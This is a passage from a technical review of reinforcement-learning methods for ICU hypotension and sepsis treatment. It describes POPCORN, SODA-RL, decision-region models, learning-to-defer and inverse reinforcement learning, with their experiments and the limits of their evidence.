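For the tiger problem, the researchers trained each method on 1,000 recorded trials and tested it on 1,000 new ones. POPCORN found better policies than two-stage training in all three variants.

In the first variant, the one with irrelevant noise, two-stage training always had the highest likelihood and always failed at the decision, even when the researchers increased the number of measurements to 16. They had seen the same pattern in the workshop version, where they gave both methods a hint about which measurement went with the rewards.

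In the second variant, the signal and the noise had the same standard deviation of 0.3, but 80% of the signal readings were missing. This resembles a hospital, where an important blood test may be done rarely and a less useful measurement taken routinely. Describing the signal still gains 0.66 nats per reading, but the average gain is only 0.13 nats per step, compared with 0.66 for the noise, so two-stage training again produced a model that described the noise.

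The third variant broke the model's assumption that measurements follow a bell curve. Listening gave one number, negative if the first door was safe and positive if the second was. Together, though, the numbers looked like a mixture of a narrow bell curve around 0 and a wide one around 1, and two-stage training recovered those two curves instead of the two doors. Its model had an average log-likelihood of −0.76, and the resulting policy had a value of −0.57. POPCORN's model fitted slightly worse, at −0.92, but its policy had a value of 0.50. The policy from a model that the researchers had fitted by hand, using the true states, had a value of only 0.20.

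Value-only training was nearly identical to POPCORN in that last variant. In the other two, it fit the data noticeably worse and trained less stably.

The sepsis simulator was a harder test. It has 1,440 true states and eight treatment combinations, and each patient's course lasts at most 20 steps and ends with a reward of +1 or −1. Futoma and colleagues added random error to its five measurements and generated 2,500 patient records, in which a simulated doctor gave the best treatment 86% of the time and otherwise chose one of the others at random. The learned models had five states.

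Giving treatments at random had a value of −0.72, and the two-stage policy was barely better. POPCORN did clearly better than both. It did about as well as value-only training, with a much better fit. But no method came near the optimal policy. The researchers attributed this to the small number of states, the measurement error and the random treatments in the data. They chose five states to show the trade-off between fit and value, not to solve the simulator.

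These tests measured the policies' true values by running them and gave the training program the exact behaviour policy, neither of which is possible with hospital records.

### Hypotension in intensive care

The hospital data covered 10,142 adult intensive care stays in MIMIC-III. Each patient had at least three mean arterial pressure (MAP) readings below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours. The model used nine measurements:

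- MAP, heart rate and urine output
- lactate, creatinine, bilirubin and platelet count
- the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathed, and the Glasgow coma score, which rates consciousness

POPCORN left missing values unfilled, since a POMDP can update its beliefs from whatever measurements are available. Every hour, the policy chose one of 20 combinations of four fluid levels, from none to 1,000–2,000 mL, and five vasopressor levels. Patients received neither treatment in about 85% of the recorded hours.

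The researchers designed the reward with an intensive care physician. A treatment earns 0 if the next MAP is 30 or lower and 1 if it is at least 65, with the reward rising gradually in between. If the patient is producing at least 30 mL of urine an hour, the reward starts to fall only at a lower pressure, because doctors then worry less about the exact pressure.

With five hidden states, POPCORN had much higher estimated policy values than two-stage training and a much better fit than value-only training. Raising λ improved the estimated value.

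To test forecasts, the researchers gave each model a patient's first 12 hours of data and had it predict up to 12 more. Two-stage training was generally the most accurate, and POPCORN was often close behind when λ was small. Value-only training's errors for MAP and urine output were several orders of magnitude larger. But POPCORN's better policies came from larger values of λ, so the model with the best forecasts did not have the best policy.

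The fitted states help explain the difference in policies. After two-stage training, the five states had very similar ranges of blood pressure, so a patient's state had little effect on the recommended treatment. POPCORN's states were further apart, and its policy was the closest to what clinicians did. The two-stage policy was less likely to recommend aggressive treatment.

In the last experiment, the researchers kept each model's transitions and measurements fixed but replaced the reward with one that penalized high lactate, a possible sign of organ damage, and solved each model again. POPCORN and two-stage training still gave reasonable policies, but value-only training did much worse. So a model that has learned something about how patients respond can be reused for a related goal.

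### Was the policy as good as the clinicians?

Futoma and colleagues concluded that POPCORN may be able to learn a policy as good as the clinicians' or slightly better. The evidence for this is weak, mainly because they used the same kind of estimate to train the policy and to judge it. They tested it on held-out patients, which guards against policies that only fit chance patterns in the training data, but not against errors that affect both groups, such as a poor estimate of what clinicians would have done. Using the same kind of estimate for both training and testing also favors POPCORN over two-stage training, which does not optimize that estimate.

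Hidden confounding is another shared error, and the method assumes there is none. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient is bleeding will choose treatment accordingly, but none of the nine measurements records bleeding directly. The POMDP's hidden states do not solve this, because the program infers them from the same measurements. Futoma and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They described the model as a convenient way to summarize a patient's history and made no claim about causes.

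Even a correct estimate would be weak evidence about survival. The reward measures blood pressure, with an allowance for urine output, and does not penalize the harm that vasopressors or excess fluid can do. It may also have been hard to earn much more reward than the clinicians did. Patients needed only three low readings to be included, so many of their hours probably earned close to the full reward already.

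### Training for more than one goal

Later work from the lab took up the problem of changing goals. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, argued that POPCORN does not generalize to rewards very different from the one used in training. Their method drops the likelihood term and trains for a range of rewards. With two goals, such as shrinking a tumour and limiting side effects, the reward is

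$$R_w = wR_1+(1-w)R_2 ,$$

and the doctor only has to say which values of w are reasonable. Training then maximizes the policy's average value over that range, while keeping its value for the original reward above a set minimum. This is possible because many different models can give equally good policies for one reward, and some of them also work well for others.

In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, the new method reduced tumour diameter by about 35% when patients could tolerate only four to six doses, while value-only training reduced it by about 20%. With more doses allowed, both methods reduced it by about 50%.

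Sharma and colleagues also used 5,939 hypotension stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database. Their model was simpler than POPCORN, with 24 observed states, no hidden ones and four treatment options. They trained it to improve blood pressure and kidney function, then shifted the goal towards oxygen levels and consciousness. Value-only training performed much worse as the goal changed, and the new method had the best estimated values overall. But they again used the same kind of importance-sampling estimate to train and judge the policies. They also did not compare the new method with POPCORN, so the experiment does not show how much it improves on POPCORN.

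Dropping the likelihood term makes the model harder to inspect. In the chemotherapy simulator, the typical error in predicting drug concentration was 1.70 with the new method, compared with 0.14 for a model trained only on likelihood. The new model overestimated the concentration late in treatment, which made its policy hold back doses when side effects mattered. In the hypotension data, some of its blood pressure predictions went against the average pattern in the records. A doctor checking such a model could easily confuse errors that exist because they improve the policy with errors caused by bad data.

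## Hypotension: staying close to clinicians and abstaining when uncertain

POPCORN searches for a single best policy. But hospital records often cannot show which of several treatments is best, and they contain almost nothing about treatments that doctors rarely give. The lab has tried four ways of dealing with such thin data:

- forbid treatments that clinicians rarely used
- offer doctors several well-supported options instead of one
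- give advice only in situations where clinicians choose differently from one another
- defer, which means leaving the whole decision to the clinician

### Forbidding rare treatments

To restrict actions, the program removes every treatment whose estimated probability under the clinicians' policy is below a cutoff, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here is an invented example with a 3% cutoff.

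| Treatment | Clinicians | Learned policy | After restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Low vasopressor dose | 8% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Medium fluid dose | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| High doses of both | 2% | 20% | 0% |

The three permitted treatments had a total probability of 80% under the learned policy, so the program divides each of their probabilities by 0.8. A 1% cutoff would have made no difference.

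Futoma and colleagues set the cutoff at 3% for POPCORN, and Peng and colleagues set it at 1% for the sepsis mixture. Futoma's group used 100 neighbours and Peng's used 300, so both rules required about three examples of a treatment. Three examples are a weak basis for an estimate. If three of 100 similar patients received a treatment, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

The cutoff also limits the importance weights. With a 3% cutoff, a single decision can multiply a patient's weight by at most 1/0.03, or about 33, while a 1% cutoff allows a factor of 100.

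Excluding treatments that clinicians rarely used does not control how often a policy uses the ones that remain. If clinicians gave a drug 4% of the time, a policy with a 3% cutoff could give it every time. The sepsis network had a cutoff but still recommended maximum doses far more often than doctors gave them.

### Offering several options

In *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL*, Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2020) added a requirement that policies stay close to clinicians' decisions overall. Their method, Safely Optimized, Diverse and Accurate Reinforcement Learning (SODA-RL), learns several policies at once. Some doctors may rely more on fluids and others on vasopressors, with similar results, and the method is meant to separate these strategies and show them to a doctor.

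Training looks for policies that are close to the clinicians' but different from each other:

$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(\pi_i,\pi_{\text{beh}})\;-\;\lambda D(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N).$$

Here ℓ is a policy's distance from the behaviour policy, D is the average distance between pairs of learned policies, and λ sets the importance of diversity. Action restriction applies to every policy, as the safety requirement. One measure of distance, which the researchers used for both terms, is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

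$$d(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}+\tfrac12\sum_a q_a\ln\frac{q_a}{p_a}.$$

If one policy splits two treatments 60/40 and another splits them 40/60, the distance is 0.08. For 90/10 and 10/90 it is 1.76.

The formula contains no reward. Futoma and colleagues had tried to train directly on the estimated value but found this difficult, as others had with complex policies and long records. They also assumed that clinicians' usual choices are mostly reasonable, so policies close to those choices should be reasonable too. They calculated each policy's value only after training. This avoids a weakness of POPCORN, whose training can exploit errors in the value estimate.

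They trained and tuned the policies on 7,000 of the hypotension stays from the POPCORN study and tested them on the other 3,142. They trained four policies at a time and kept those with an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 50 at the last time step. The clinicians' average return was 37.90.

| Variant | Policies kept | Estimated value | ESS | Distance from clinicians | Distance between policies |
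|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3 | 35.43 | 222 | 0.62 | 2.05 |
| No closeness term | 4 | 35.86 | 311 | 1.39 | 3.27 |
| No diversity term | 4 | 36.74 | 284 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| No restriction | 2 | 41.74 | 235 | 0.92 | 2.90 |

The full method found three distinct policies with an average value about 7% below the clinicians'. Without the diversity term, all four policies were nearly the same. Without the closeness term, they differed more from each other but were more than twice as far from clinical practice.

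The unrestricted policies had the highest score, and their ESS was about the same as the full method's. But about 29,000 times they gave more than a 1% chance to a treatment below the 3% cutoff. Importance sampling provides little information about such treatments. Suppose that 30% of the time, a policy gives a drug that no similar patient received. The records contain only the treatments it would give the other 70% of the time, and weighted importance sampling averages over those, so the estimate would be the same even if the drug killed every patient. A high estimated value is therefore weak evidence when the policy often leaves the range of recorded practice, even if its ESS is respectable. None of the policies from the other six unrestricted variants in the study reached an ESS of 50.

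For example, SODA-RL's cutoff left 14 of the 20 treatments available for one 79-year-old patient. One policy strongly favoured a low vasopressor dose without fluid, which is what the patient's doctor gave. Another favoured a medium dose, and the last spread its probability over several alternatives. Futoma and colleagues suggested that experts could review such options against patient charts and perhaps compare them in a trial.

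### Advising only where clinicians disagree

SODA-RL still gives advice every hour, even when nearly all doctors would do the same thing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead looked for the decisions on which doctors differ, first in a workshop paper, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), and then in a full study, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022). The full study covered 15,653 stays in MIMIC-III and reduced the treatments to four: none, fluids, vasopressors or both.

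The program first learns which measurements best predict treatment and uses them to judge how similar two patients are. It then checks each hour when a patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) was below 65 mmHg. An hour counts as a decision point if at least 20 close matches received one treatment and at least 20 received another.

Next, the program groups similar decision points into decision regions. It splits a group if the patients who received different treatments differ too much on any measurement, since the treatments may then have gone to different kinds of patients. It also splits a group if patients often leave it and return within three steps, because such loops could make a policy appear able to put off a bad outcome forever. This reduced 102,844 hours of low blood pressure to 19 regions.

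The regions become the states of a small Markov decision process. The program counts how often patients moved from one region to another after each treatment, and how often they lived or died. It treats consecutive hours in one region as a single visit and drops the time between regions. With so few states, ordinary value iteration finds the best policy, and a doctor can see every recommendation on one chart.

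The researchers tried three rewards, based on survival, the risk of death and MAP. They scored all the policies on one scale, which combined MAP with a penalty of 1 for death. The clinicians scored −0.67 and the learned policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30. The learned policies had an ESS between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for the clinicians. This was much higher than in the lab's earlier hypotension work, partly because each stay had fewer decisions to reweight. The researchers also capped the largest 5% of weights, which makes the estimates steadier but biases them.

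Most of the apparent gain must come from blood pressure. About 11% of patients in the cohort died within 30 days, so if the test patients were typical, preventing every death would improve the score by only about 0.11. The treatment labels are also a concern, because patients who received fluids and then a vasopressor during one visit were labeled "both". That group therefore includes patients who got the second treatment because the first had failed.

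Zhang and colleagues put more weight on expert review than on these scores, and the reviewers found both sensible and doubtful advice. In one region with borderline low pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements, doctors tended to give vasopressors, while two of the three policies recommended no treatment, which the reviewers found reasonable. In two other regions, the policies recommended both treatments for patients who had already received high doses. Some of these patients also needed a lot of oxygen, and doctors may have held back fluid to keep it out of the patients' lungs.

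Most worryingly, two of the policies recommended doing nothing in the two regions with the lowest blood pressure. The researchers suggested that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, so the data showed little benefit from treatment. They also read the clinical notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the program. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing a vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular choices.

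### Deferring now or later

A program can also defer a decision to the clinician, but it has to choose when. Most methods choose by comparing the program and the expert on the current decision alone. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) instead compared deferring now with waiting one more step.

The difference matters because the patient may be in worse condition if the clinician takes over later. Suppose an HIV patient's viral load will be low at the next visit whoever chooses the drugs, so a method that considered only that viral load would have no reason to defer. The chance that drug resistance develops is 40% if the program chooses and 10% if the clinician does. The clinician will take over after that visit either way, and later care is worth 10 points without resistance and 2 with it. Deferring now is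 worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

Joshi and colleagues also gave deferral a cost c, because clinicians' time is limited. The program defers if

$$\Pr\bigl(V_{\text{program now}} < V_{\text{clinician now}} - c\bigr) > \tau .$$

Both values allow for further deferrals later. To calculate the probability, the program draws many models of how patients respond, all consistent with the data, and counts how often deferring is better. If deferring is better in 80 of 100 models, the probability is 0.8, and the program defers if the threshold τ is below 0.8. In the example, deferring is better if c is less than 2.4.

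The program can also show the clinician why a predicted outcome is uncertain by splitting its variance into a part due to limited data and a part due to chance in the patient's course. In one diabetes example, limited data accounted for only about 1% of the variance, so more records would have helped little.

The tests used an artificial problem, a diabetes simulator and the HIV records from the lab's earlier work.

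| Test | Program alone | Expert alone | With deferral | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% |

Deferral did better than either the program or the expert alone, although its margin over the expert in the first HIV case was within the reported uncertainty. In both HIV cases, it also did much better than two existing methods that consider only the current decision. Planning with a single model instead of many, and so not allowing for uncertainty, reduced the score in the first HIV case from 14.79 to 9.31.

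No doctor took over in these tests. The diabetes "expert" was another learned policy, and in the HIV tests deferral meant switching to a therapy from guidelines or clinical collaborators. Joshi and colleagues did not test the method on hypotension.

### Using clinicians' choices as evidence

The methods so far use clinicians' choices to limit what a program may recommend. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses those choices to learn how patients respond to treatment. If competent doctors consistently choose one treatment over another, the one they avoid is probably worse, even if the data contain no example of its use.

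Suppose 40% of very sick patients recover on treatment A and nobody has received treatment B. With no data on B, a simple model might give it a 50% chance of recovery and so recommend it over A. Inverse Transition Learning requires every treatment that doctors avoided to be worth at least ε less than the ones they chose. If recovery is worth 10 points and death 0, A is worth 4. With ε = 1, B can be worth at most 3, so its estimated chance of recovery must be 30% or lower. This addresses the error of the early sepsis policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

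If doctors used several treatments in the same state, the method requires the treatments' values to be within ε of each other. It then finds the transition probabilities that meet all these conditions and are closest to the recorded frequencies. A Bayesian version samples many such models to show how much remains uncertain.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on hypotension records from MIMIC-IV. In 100% of states, the resulting policy chose a treatment that clinicians had used in that state, compared with 52% for a model fitted by counting. The conditions practically guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence of better outcomes. Simulated worlds were a fairer test because the researchers knew the right answers. In ten random worlds, the method picked a near-optimal action in 76% of states, against 43% for counting, but the simulated experts were near-optimal by design. With real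 records, the method counts every treatment that appears in a state as acceptable, so a single recorded mistake can distort its results.

### Mistakes or missing information?

Two other projects from the lab used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain a set of decisions, but they treated unusual decisions in opposite ways.

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, treated them as likely mistakes. They inferred clinicians' priorities from 4,488 hypotension patients and 6,224 sepsis patients, then scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of what those priorities implied. In the main analysis, they removed the half of patient records with the largest shortfalls and inferred the priorities again. They removed whole records because they assumed that a record with some poor decisions probably contains others.

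After pruning, the inferred priorities for hypotension penalized signs of severe liver damage more heavily. The analysis also suggested that Black patients with hypotension would gain more from consensus treatment than white patients would (p = 0.026), but the difference was small and was one of many comparisons. The pruned patients were no more likely to have died in hospital than the others, so it is hard to tell whether their doctors made mistakes or responded to something unusual about them.

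In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) assumed the doctors had good reasons for their decisions and asked how much information must be missing from the records. Their program first finds one reward that explains as many decisions as possible. It then finds the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that would make the remaining decisions look sensible.

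For hypotension, the shared reward explained 63% of treatment choices, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. Some improvement was likely because each patient had 120 adjustable numbers. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It averaged 5.6 when the program used all 14 recorded clinical variables and 13.7 when it used only the time. Adding variables that predict treatment poorly hardly changed the size. Larger adjustments therefore seem to reflect missing information that matters for treatment, but they could also reflect plain mistakes.

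### The case against staying close

Staying close to clinicians preserves the mistakes they share. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review of the field, notes that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the recorded decisions were already optimal, which may be false. Pruning does not solve this, because it compares each doctor with the consensus. If most doctors give too much fluid, those who give less are the most likely to be pruned.

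Staying close to what clinicians already do also rules out new treatments. Futoma and colleagues reply that past records cannot show what an untried treatment would do, whether or not clinicians were right to avoid it. This is a good reason not to recommend one from the records alone, but current practice may still not be best, and finding out would take a trial.

Common treatments can be confounded too, which is a harder problem. A drug that half of similar patients received passes any cutoff, but doctors may have given it to the half who looked sicker. This matters most for the decision-point method, which selects cases where patients with similar records got different treatments. Zhang and colleagues treated these as cases where doctors disagreed. Benac and colleagues use the same term, "decision regions", for places where important information may be missing from the record. If a region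 is missing such information, the doctors may not have disagreed, and comparing their treatments would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues accept that some regions may be confounded and rely on experts to spot them.

Deferral avoids recommending a doubtful treatment, but it helps only if the clinician does better than the program in those cases. Joshi and colleagues state this assumption and warn that a biased expert will make biased decisions. The program also estimates the clinician's advantage from past records, so confounding can lead it to defer at the wrong times. A patient with few matches in the data may be just as unfamiliar to the clinician, but the clinician can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague before deciding.
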